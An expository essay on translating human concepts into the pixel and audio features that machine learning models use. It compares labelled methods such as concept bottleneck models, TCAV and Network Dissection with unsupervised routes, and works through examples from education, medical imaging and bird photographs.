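# Translating human concepts into the pixels and audio frequencies that models work with: labelled and unsupervised routes

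## Why scientific questions are hard to put in pixels and audio frequencies

Machine learning models for images and sound take in long lists of numbers. For a photograph, these are the brightness and colour values of the pixels. For a recording, they are air pressures at successive instants, or the energy in each frequency band in each short interval. Scientists who use such models usually want to know about other things, such as whether a dolphin's dorsal fin has a notch, whether a tissue sample contains glands, or which call a bird gives before it takes off. Interpretable machine learning, the field that studies how to make models understandable to people, has no general method for connecting these things to the numbers.

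A single input number, such as one pixel value, is a low-level feature. A concept is a property that people can name or recognise and can use in a question, such as "dorsal fin" or the spoken word "seven". The definition includes recognition because some concepts have no convenient word. For example, the user survey for *FaCT* (2025), a method for explaining the decisions of neural networks, showed participants a simple visual concept that is easy to see but hard to name. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, so Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, works from the roles that concepts play and leaves their nature open.

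### A question about columns that already mean something

Scientific questions are easier to express in terms of a model's inputs when those inputs already stand for human concepts, unlike pixels or audio frequencies. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using school records from Portugal. The records include each student's grades in Portuguese and mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 20, and 30 other columns such as age and parents' education. An educator wants to know how mathematical skill relates to language skill. She uses the grades as proxies for the skills and writes her question as E[Y | X_p], the average mathematics grade, Y, among students with a given Portuguese grade, X_p. This is an estimand, the exact quantity she wants to know, defined as a property of the distribution that the data come from, without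 reference to any model.

A model enters as a tool for working the estimand out. In supervised learning, a program adjusts a function until its outputs come close to the known answers for a set of examples, in this case the mathematics grades. (Unsupervised learning has no such answers to go by and looks for structure in the inputs alone.) If training penalises the squared error, the best possible model is m(x) = E[Y | X = x], the expected mathematics grade given all the columns at once. The educator asked about one column, so she averages over the rest:

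E[Y | X_p] = E[ m(X) | X_p ]

In practice, she takes all the students with a Portuguese grade of, for example, 12, has the model predict each one's mathematics grade from all their columns, and averages the predictions. She then repeats this for each of the other Portuguese grades. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a recipe a property descriptor, a function that turns a model, plus some knowledge of the distribution of the inputs, into the estimand. They require it to be continuous, so that a model close to the best possible one gives an answer close to the right one. Two errors remain, because the trained model differs from the ideal model and the averages come from a finite sample. The last step of the method is to estimate their size.

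A straight line that predicts mathematics grades from Portuguese grades alone has a slope of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91) and a mean squared error of 16.0 on the test data. A three-layer neural network that uses all the columns reduces the error to 8.9, but an educator can't interpret its individual weights. The property descriptor can still extract the relationship from the network, and mathematics grades appear to depend on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17. Outside that range there are few students and the confidence intervals are wide, mostly because of model error.

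The educator can sort students by their Portuguese grade and write it into her estimand as X_p because the grade is a column of the input. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two extremes of data. In tabular data, each column is meaningful by itself, such as age or the number of past strokes, whereas in raw data such as images and sound files, a single pixel or bit "is not useful on its own".

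### Four pixels in a ring

A four-pixel example makes the claim about single pixels exact. The pixels form a ring and are numbered 1 to 4 in order, so pixel 1 touches pixels 2 and 4 and is opposite pixel 3. Exactly two pixels are bright in every image. There are six possible images, all equally likely, and Y = 1 if the two bright pixels are adjacent.

| Bright pixels | Adjacent | Y |
|---|---|---|
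| 1 and 2 | yes | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | yes | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | yes | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | no | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | no | 0 |

Over all six images, P(Y = 1) is 4/6, or 2/3. The educator's estimand for pixel 1 is also 2/3, whether the pixel is bright or dark, because each case leaves three images and the bright pixels are adjacent in two of them. By symmetry, the same holds for every other pixel. A researcher who plotted E[Y | X_p] for each pixel would therefore get four flat lines, even from a perfect model.

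Other property descriptors also give correct results that wouldn't lead anyone to think of adjacency. Conditional feature importance measures how much worse a model predicts after someone scrambles one feature while keeping its dependence on the others. In the ring, any three pixels determine the fourth, so this scrambling changes nothing and every pixel scores zero. SAGE, which divides a model's total predictive gain among the features, gives each pixel exactly a quarter.

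The concept "adjacent", by contrast, determines Y. If C is 1 when the bright pixels are adjacent and 0 when they are not, then E[Y | C = 1] = 1 and E[Y | C = 0] = 0. C carries all 0.92 bits of information about Y, while any one pixel carries none. So the method for the grades fails on the ring only because the question uses the wrong variable.

With four pixels one can write the right variable down by hand: C = (x1 + x3)(x2 + x4), where each x is 1 for a bright pixel and 0 for a dark one. Nobody can write such a formula for a dorsal fin. Nor does going through the cases help. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, consider checking a model against human judgement on every possible input, and point out that the table grows exponentially with the number of features. For a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels it has 2^100 rows, about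 1.3 × 10^30. (They put this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is far too high a comparison, but no one will fill in the table either way.)

The ring is an extreme case, built so that single pixels carry no information. In real photographs they carry a little. A blue pixel in the corner makes open water more likely, and therefore a dolphin. But what that pixel shows changes when the photographer turns the camera, even if the same fin is still in view. Sound poses a similar problem. If a speaker says "seven" a tenth of a second later, nearly every number in the recording changes. A child and a grown man also put the energy of the same word into different frequency bands.

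### Recognising a concept and changing it

The ring example needed a translation, a map from inputs to concepts. A function that turns an input into a score for one concept is called a concept detector. Barbiero and colleagues take the score to be the probability that the input belongs to the concept. They define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those that satisfy all the descriptions and the descriptions are exactly those true of all the objects. In the ring example, the description "adjacent" is paired with the first four images in the table.

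Given a detector, the educator's method works again. One averages the model's predictions over the images that have the concept, and then over those that lack it:

E[Y | C] = E[ m(X) | C ]

This equation holds in the ring because the image fixes C. It can fail for a concept that depends on something outside the frame, such as the age of an animal, because that concept may carry information about Y that is missing from the model's input. Using the equation also requires a good detector. If a detector makes a single mistake and classifies the image with bright pixels 1 and 2 as "not adjacent", the estimate for non-adjacent images moves from 0 to 1/3, even though the model is perfect. A researcher would need some reliable labels to correct the estimate.

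Many scientific questions go beyond recognition. An educator may want to know how one student's expected mathematics grade varies with study time when the student's other recorded features stay the same. If the data are in a table, she can overwrite one cell. Even that is risky, because the new row may describe a student who could not exist, and Freiesleben and colleagues insist that inference about the world requires realistic data. When they needed extra data for the grades example, they shifted the Portuguese grades by at most three points, reasoning that performance varies from day to day and teachers grade inconsistently.

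To change a concept in an image, someone has to produce a new, realistic image in which nothing else has changed, because there is no single cell to overwrite as there is in a table. A detector does not supply this other half of the translation, because it gives many images the same score and so has no unique inverse. If pixels 1 and 2 are bright and we want the same image without adjacency, we could make either pixels 1 and 3 or pixels 2 and 4 bright instead, and each option moves one bright pixel. Which one counts as "the same image otherwise" depends on which other concepts should stay fixed, perhaps the position of the left-hand pixel or the brightness of the top row. Switching off one pixel would be simpler, but images with one bright pixel never occur, so a scientist would learn nothing about Y from the model's output. A biologist who wants a picture of the same dolphin with a shorter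 fin has the same difficulty, and also has to deal with the fin's shadow and the waterline.

A detector trained on labelled photographs may recognise fins well but be useless for drawing them, and a program that generates convincing dolphins may offer no control over the fin alone. Estimating E[Y | C] only requires recognising the concept, but answering questions about a change in one concept also requires producing it.

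### Parts of a model and the model as a whole

A trained neural network would already contain the translation if one of its units, or neurons, stood for "fin" as plainly as a column in the school records stands for the Portuguese grade. Scientists could then read the concept off the network. A network computes in layers, and each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, its activations. These lists are points in a space with one axis for each unit of the layer. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, and a concept direction is one along which the score for a concept rises. Researchers often call all of these "features", and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four uses of the word, for single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and the nodes of a circuit.

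Freiesleben and colleagues argue against relying on this. They call a model elementwise representational if all its variables, relations and parameters stand for something in the world. Their standard example is Newton's description of the Earth and the Moon, with its masses and law of attraction. The straight line through the grades also qualifies, apart from its noise term, because its slope stands for the strength of an association. Scientists build such models by hand from background knowledge and can draw conclusions from single parts. The weights of a trained neural network have no such counterparts in the world. Neural networks are instead holistically representational, which means that only the model as a whole stands for something. Under squared error, it stands for the conditional expectation E[Y | X]. This is enough for a property descriptor, which uses the model only as a map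 from inputs to outputs.

Freiesleben and colleagues call the analysis of single model elements "a hopeless enterprise" for scientific inference. The opposing view is that networks build up from pixels to shapes to objects, so their deeper units stand for things in the world, at a coarser grain. Against this view, Freiesleben and colleagues cite a unit that responds strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They add that intervening on units that seem to represent a concept generally fails to change the prediction as the concept would lead one to expect, and that dropout, a common training technique, is designed to discourage single units from taking on fixed meanings.

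That conclusion is convincing only for single units of networks trained in the ordinary way. A direction can track a concept that no single unit tracks, and researchers can train a network under constraints that tie its units to concepts. Estimating E[Y | C] also does not require the predictive model to represent the concept. A separate detector, or a person who can recognise the concept, can sort the images while the model supplies the predictions.

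### Auditing a model and learning about the world

Whether a researcher has to find a concept inside the model depends on the researcher's goal. An auditor examines a model to debug it, to check it against legal or ethical norms or to find out what it responds to. A scientist, as Freiesleben and colleagues use the term, cares about the model only so far as its properties reveal something about the phenomenon. In an earlier preprint of the article, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) describe the auditor as sceptical, with some standard to hold the model to, and the scientist as trusting the model and hoping to learn from it. Scientists need both attitudes, starting with scepticism, because they need grounds for trusting a model before they learn from it.

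*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. An auditor learns something real about the model from this, but for a biologist it is a warning, because the association between fish and fingers comes from how people photograph fish. The association exists in the photographs, and a property descriptor applied to the concept "fingers" would correctly show it. A property descriptor gives access only to the distribution behind the data, and establishing that an association is causal takes further assumptions or experiments.

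Other papers make related distinctions. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring feature importance, separates three estimands: the importance of a feature to one fitted model, to the learning algorithm that produced it, and to the true relationship in the population. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) notes that Newton's law is equally easy to understand whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or is set to 1. Someone can therefore understand a model completely even if it describes gravity incorrectly.

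Most existing tools for images serve people who audit models. The best known are attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on a prediction. Rudin and colleagues compare them to an estate agent who says that the roof and backyard determined the price of a house but doesn't explain how. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), these maps show where the influential regions are and how much they matter, but don't give reasons in the terms pathologists think in, such as gland formation and immune infiltration. Ecologists who predict where species live from aerial or satellite pictures want explanations that hold across a landscape, and *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) finds pixel-level maps of single predictions poorly suited to that. It counts only three ecological studies that had used the best-known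 method for testing a model's sensitivity to concepts, or an adaptation of it.

### How central the problem is

The strongest statement of the problem is in the 2024 version of the article on property descriptors, where Freiesleben and colleagues call translating between low-level features and concepts in images, audio and video "one of the most pressing problems of IML research" (IML is interpretable machine learning). They describe a labelled route, which learns concept detectors from examples that people have marked as having or lacking the concept. It includes concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the target. They also describe an unsupervised route, which constrains learning so that concepts emerge from unlabelled data. One example is causal representation learning, which looks for the underlying variables that generated the data.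 In the 2022 preprint, they already described such translations as notoriously difficult to find, but added only that "deep learning may help here". They did not mention the unsupervised proposals or rank the problem. They therefore rated the problem more highly in 2024, but their only argument for the ranking is the difficulty itself, so it should count as an informed opinion.

Rudin and colleagues independently make the same distinction between routes. Their ten grand challenges for interpretable machine learning include supervised and unsupervised disentanglement, where "disentanglement" means that all the information about a concept at some layer of a network passes through one designated unit. Researchers choose the concepts in advance in the supervised challenge, but cannot in the unsupervised one, either because there are too many or because nobody knows them yet. The main example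 of the unsupervised challenge is materials science, where the geometric patterns that govern how a material behaves often have no definition before someone discovers them. Rudin and colleagues describe these two challenges as "more exotic" than classical ones such as building small decision trees. Their survey also covers tabular data, where the translation problem hardly exists.

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 organise the field around the problem Freiesleben and colleagues describe, though they seldom state it in the same words. Sharkey and colleagues divide research on network internals into two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and then look for the role of each part, while in concept-based interpretability they start with a set of concepts and look for the corresponding parts. Sharkey and colleagues find open problems in both, since the methods for taking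 networks apart lack solid theory, and detectors trained on activations need carefully chosen data and well-defined concepts. They also list learning about the world from a model's representations as a goal of the field, and ask what this might teach us about protein folding or disease. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods in computer vision, criticises concept-based methods for requiring much human work to define the concepts, and identifies a major open question about whether explanations reflect what the model actually does.

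The definition of a concept is itself unsettled. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) lists how to define a class of explanations mathematically as an open problem, and gives concept explanations as one of two examples. Barbiero and colleagues had offered a formal definition of concepts the year before.

*Glyph* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the gap in medicine. It extracts candidate concepts from clinical data without labels, then tries to interpret them automatically. An interpretation counts as successful if it tells cases apart with at least 75% accuracy. Among candidates linked to future disease, it succeeded for 88.6% of those drawn from the text of radiology reports and 52.5% of those drawn from the scans, which it tried to interpret using the corresponding reports. The comparison favours text because reports describe clinical findings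 outright. Many of the image concepts that failed the test still had an identifiable meaning when radiologists looked at the scans themselves, so part of the shortfall comes from how the reports are worded.

The most recent of the large reviews, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives the problem less prominence. It surveys interpretability for the sake of AI safety, and its chapter on open problems has headings for evaluation, scale and alignment but none specifically for translation. Barez, Wu and colleagues write that models built on predefined concepts suit cases where people already know which concepts matter, while methods that discover structure suit cases where they do not. That gives a biologist with a field guide full of named body parts a reason to begin with labels.

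## The case for labelling the concepts first

The labelled route starts from vocabulary that biologists already agree on. If a biologist asks whether older dolphins have more notches in their fins, colleagues with the same field guide will understand "notch" in much the same way. The detector should therefore respond to what biologists call a notch, and they can measure its errors by comparing its scores with their own judgement.

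Been Kim, then a research scientist at Google Brain, argued for labelling concepts first in a Quanta Magazine interview, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*. In her team's medical projects, the experts usually had a list of concepts they cared about and did not want a program to generate another. One doctor who treated diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, already had many hypotheses about a model and wanted to test exactly those. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) makes the same argument about flu. Doctors know that fever is a symptom, so they want to know how fever relates to a model's diagnosis, whatever other patterns a program might find.

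### Human judgement as the yardstick

The oldest labelled proposal that Freiesleben and colleagues cite, from 2013, aims to reproduce human judgement. In *Visual Concept Learning*, Jia, Abbott and colleagues showed people five example photographs and asked which of twenty new ones belonged to the same concept. Five Dalmatians suggest the concept "Dalmatian", even though they also fit "dog", whereas five dogs of different breeds suggest "dog".

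Their program imitates this with Bayes' rule. Each candidate concept h is a branch of ImageNet, a large hierarchy of labelled photographs, and |h| is the number of most specific classes on that branch. If the N examples are random draws from the concept, then for every branch that contains them all

P(h | examples) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)^N

Suppose that "dog" covers 100 classes and "Dalmatian" only one. The prior P(h) that Jia and colleagues used, which favours medium-sized concepts, then prefers "dog" by about 61 to 1. A single photograph of a Dalmatian is 100 times as likely under the narrow concept, which leaves "Dalmatian" ahead by only 1.6 to 1. After five such photographs, it leads by more than 100 million to 1. (This calculation assumes perfect recognition. The program itself allows for the mistakes of its image classifier, which named the right class for only 41% of test photographs.)

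The program reached an average precision of 72.8 out of 100, compared with 61.7 for the best method that relied on image recognition alone. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 67.0. Individual participants scored 75.5 when compared with the four others who had done the same task, so people disagree noticeably even about everyday concepts, and some of a detector's measured error comes from that disagreement. Jia and colleagues also found that answers taken strictly from the ImageNet branch behind the examples differed a great deal from people's answers, so an official taxonomy is not a safe substitute for asking the people who use the words.

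### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the vocabulary inside the predictive model. A first function, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores ĉ, one for each concept that people chose in advance. A second function, f, turns those scores into a prediction ŷ of the target:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function f receives only the scores. To convert an ordinary network, one resizes a layer to have one unit per concept, then trains each unit to match the labels for its concept. Every training image needs labels for both the concepts and the target, but new images need no labels.

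Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the target from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once. With squared errors, it minimises the sum, over all training examples, of

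(f(g(x)) − y)² + λ × Σ_j (g_j(x) − c_j)²

where j runs over the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concept labels matter. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores them, and as λ grows very large, joint training turns into sequential training.

The choice between independent and joint training matters to a scientist because it affects what f estimates. Under squared error, independent training makes f an estimate of E[Y | C = c], the expected target given the true concepts, which is the kind of estimand the educator wanted for her school grades. That estimate does not use the images. The model g uses them to supply concept scores for unlabelled images. Under joint training, f can no longer be interpreted this way, because g may adjust the concepts to improve the prediction. A score can then carry information about the target that is not part of the concept,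 a problem known as leakage.

The first test used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of patients with or at risk of osteoarthritis. The target was a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts were signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. For comparison, Koh and colleagues trained a standard network on the target alone and then tried to recover the concepts from its activations with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. (Researchers use similar probes to look for phonemes and words in audio models.)

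| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, with probes for the concepts | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee errors are root mean squared errors, with the concepts measured in standard deviations. All three bottleneck versions predicted the knee grade at least as well as the standard network. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two versions' error rates were over six points higher.

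The bottleneck models predicted concepts much more accurately than the probes did. Koh and colleagues conclude that people who know their concepts in advance should train with them instead of looking for them in the network afterwards. The comparison favours the bottleneck, since training adjusted many of its layers to the concept labels, while a probe can only reweight features learned for another task. But it shows that a scientist can't assume that a network trained only for prediction will contain her concepts in an easily readable form.

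### Correcting a concept by hand

If a bottleneck model mistakes a smudge on an X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can overwrite the bone spur score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the birds also improved substantially, but only after the simulated expert had corrected several groups of related attributes, partly because the program chose the groups at random.

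The benefit of correcting concepts depended on how the model was trained. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its f had learned from true labels. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the other two. In a joint model that gave the concept labels little weight (λ = 0.01), replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error, so the scores did not quite match the concepts they were named after. Correction was also less effective with a linear f than with a three-layer one, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

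Overwriting a score resembles overwriting a cell in the school records, but it only shows how the model's prediction depends on that score. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the score for swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis. The correction also does not produce an image of the same knee without the swelling.

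The bottleneck also offered some protection against misleading backgrounds, like the fishermen's fingers that served as a clue to the fish. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and another during testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training photographs show it against several backgrounds, and the background is a poor clue to the attribute. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to help.

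### Where the knee and bird labels came from

The labelled route is meant to measure errors against human judgement, so it matters who made the labels. For the knees, two radiologists gave each X-ray an overall grade, and a third settled the more serious disagreements. Two readers also scored the narrowing of the joint space, but each of the other signs had only one reader. Nobody assessed most of the signs in participants who showed no osteoarthritis at any visit, and those signs are recorded as zero in the dataset that Koh and colleagues used.

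The bird labels are weaker. Each came from a single online worker with no special knowledge of birds, and some workers wrote "red" where others wrote "rufous", a reddish brown. To remove this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. Females and young birds that look different therefore have the wrong labels. The vote also lets a network that recognises the species fill in the wing colour without using the wing. An attribute error of 3% therefore shows only that the scores match the species' shared labels, which may not describe the bird in the picture.

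Both targets also suit the method unusually well. Radiologists use the signs to grade a knee, and birdwatchers use the attributes to tell species apart, so it is unsurprising that ten signs are enough to predict the knee's grade. But if a biologist asks what predicts a dolphin's survival, the answer may involve features that her field guide doesn't name, and a bottleneck restricted to the guide's terms would discard them.

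### Concept activation vectors

Often the model already exists and nobody wants to retrain it. Kim mentions the many models in use at Google that engineers had built without interpretability in mind. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for such cases, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), and presents it as a translation between a network's numbers and human concepts.

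To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points towards the side with the striped pictures.

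She then takes photographs of zebras and works out, for each photograph x, whether the network's zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v. If ∇h(x) is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations, the answer is the sign of

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

In a layer with two units, v might be (0.6, 0.8). For a photograph with gradient (2, −1), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the zebra score would rise. For one with gradient (−1, 0.5), S is −0.2 and the zebra score would fall. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. A rise of 0.004 counts as much as a rise of 0.4, so a TCAV score of 0.8 does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction.

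Any two piles of pictures produce some vector, even if the first pile has no theme. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different pile of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but this test ruled it out. The test doesn't show whether the vector stands for the concept or for something else the example pictures share. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example pictures of CEOs showed suits.

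The method needs few labels. Thirty pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that "arms" mattered to a network's recognition of dumbbells. This fits earlier work, where a network's idealised image of a dumbbell included an arm.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where the correct answer was approximately known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it depended on the caption. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed this dependence. Fifty people used attribution maps of two of the networks to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

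### The retinopathy case

The medical test in the same paper used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most advanced). Doctors decide the level by looking for particular signs, so the vocabulary already existed. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to signs that doctors associate with that level and a low score to one that they don't. According to *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), which spells out the abbreviations in the original chart, the high-scoring signs include scars from laser treatment, bleeding in front of the retina and new blood vessels, and the low-scoring one is venous beading.

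At level 1, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher level received a fairly high score. This fit the network's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight at level 1. She learned something about the network that she could check against its known mistakes, but she learned nothing new about the disease, which was not the purpose of the analysis.

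*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) applies TCAV to retinopathy grading in much the same way as earlier work, testing each concept against 20 sets of negative examples. Researchers are also starting to use TCAV in ecology, where the 2026 landscape dataset could save them from collecting new examples of each concept for every model.

### Asking whether a concept is necessary or sufficient

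A TCAV score can't show whether every image that a network classifies as "doctor" contains a lab coat. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili therefore replace the single score with four, which measure whether a concept's presence is necessary for a class, whether its presence is sufficient, whether its absence is necessary, and whether its absence is sufficient.

They also drop the assumption that a concept lies along one direction. They cut the network at some layer, keep the part before the cut fixed, and retrain a copy of the rest to detect the concept instead of the original class. If the copy fails to detect the concept, they conclude that the remaining layers could not have used it. Otherwise they run the original network and the copy on unlabelled images and look for counterexamples. If no image scores high for "doctor" and low for "lab coat", the lab coat counts as necessary for "doctor". The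 measure runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no relationship.

In an experiment with pictures of dogs and cats that had the matching word written on them, a linear detector at an early layer gave four similar scores, missing the relationship between the caption "cat" and the class "dog". The retrained copy scored the caption's absence at 0.78 as a necessary condition for "dog" and 0.89 as a sufficient one. At a later layer, moving the activations towards the caption "cat" raised the "dog" score for every image tested, although no dog in the training data had that caption. The kind of derivative TCAV uses was therefore misleading here, in a setting close to the one where Kim and colleagues had found that it worked. This makes a TCAV score on its own weak evidence about how a network uses a concept.

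Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili call the relationships they measure causal, which is too strong. They compare two sets of predictions on the same images, and if lab coats and doctors always appear together in those images, the coat will seem necessary for the network's prediction even if the network ignores it. They accept that the choice of images affects the scores and ask for a realistic sample. A scientist can still use the result as a measure of association between the concept and the class in that sample.

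To combine several concepts, they fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the concept scores. For a network that graded 16,249 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the branches with more signs of damage usually led to higher grades, as doctors would expect. They don't report how often the tree's predictions matched the network's grades for these X-rays, so it is unclear how much of the network's behaviour the tree captures.

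### Network Dissection

Labels can also show where in an image a concept appears. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined several image collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and added labels for textures, scenes and colours. They used the resulting dataset, Broden, to check whether single units of a network match single labelled concepts.

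For each unit, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the image and mark the region above that level. Then they compare the marked region M with the region L that people outlined for a concept, using the intersection over union across the whole dataset:

IoU = (area in both M and L) / (area in M or L or both)

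A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the area where it overlaps the human outline, divided by the total area the two cover, is above 0.04. This threshold is low. If the unit and the outline each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since together they cover 192 pixels and 8/192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

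Human raters checked the resulting names. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, they accepted 71% of the names, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the names, because Broden had too few words for the simple colours and textures found there. In general, a unit that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score, even if its meaning is clear to a person.

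Bau and colleagues also rotated the activations of the last convolutional layer at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. Single units in this network were more meaningful than arbitrary directions, which is some reason not to dismiss them altogether, but doesn't make them good translations of human concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, that even the matches overlap poorly with the human outlines, and that a match doesn't show whether the network would behave differently without the unit. A biologist could use the method to see which concepts a network has units for, but an overlap of 4% doesn't guarantee a fin detector good enough for her to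 use.

### What the labels cost

The standard objection to labelling concepts first is the price of the labels, though for everyday concepts it can be low. Jia and colleagues paid five cents for each set of twenty judgements, so their 400,000 judgements cost about $1,000 before any fees. Expert labels cost more. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes labelled sets of concepts as hard to create, especially in medical imaging. The number of labels needed can also be large. The bird dataset originally had 312 attributes for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million labels, each from only one untrained person.

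Koh and colleagues reply that good concept labels can reduce the number of images required. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. A doctor who already has to look at an X-ray may need little extra time to record the signs, whereas a new X-ray requires another patient. On the bird images, the joint bottleneck was only slightly more accurate than the standard network when training images were scarce, and was not more accurate with the full set.

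A simplified calculation by Koh and colleagues suggests when to expect a saving. They assume that the concepts are linear functions of d normally distributed inputs, plus noise with variance σ_C², and that the target is a linear function of the k concepts, plus noise with variance σ_Y². With many training examples, the excess error of an independent bottleneck (its error above the unavoidable minimum), divided by that of a standard model, is at most

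((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the limit is 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the limit rises to about 0.5. Real networks are not linear, but the formula gives a reason to spend money on a few reliable labels before collecting many careless ones.

Another reply is to reuse labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) turn a trained network into a bottleneck model using concepts learned from other datasets. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the steps. For each concept, one collects examples with and without it and computes a direction in activation space, either from a linear probe or from the difference between the two average activations. These directions form a concept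 bank. Each new image gets a score for every direction, and a simple classifier predicts the target from the scores. The examples for the bank can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the concepts in the images for the new task (*Explain via Any Concept*, 2024).

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that converting a model into a post-hoc bottleneck need not reduce performance, but *Explain via Any Concept* lists these bottlenecks among the models that are less accurate than their unrestricted counterparts. The disagreement may be partly due to a variant that also passes the original activations directly to the final classifier. This variant preserves accuracy, but its predictions no longer depend only on the concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned about such side channels, because correcting a concept does not cleanly change the prediction if the classifier also receives information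 about that concept by another path.

People who use a shared bank also need to check its detectors on their own data. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili examined concept detectors that other researchers had trained on Broden and found that those for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" all responded most strongly to dirt fields, such as a racecourse. A biologist who borrows a fin detector should label a few hundred of her own photographs to see whether it still finds fins, which takes far less work than labelling enough to train one.

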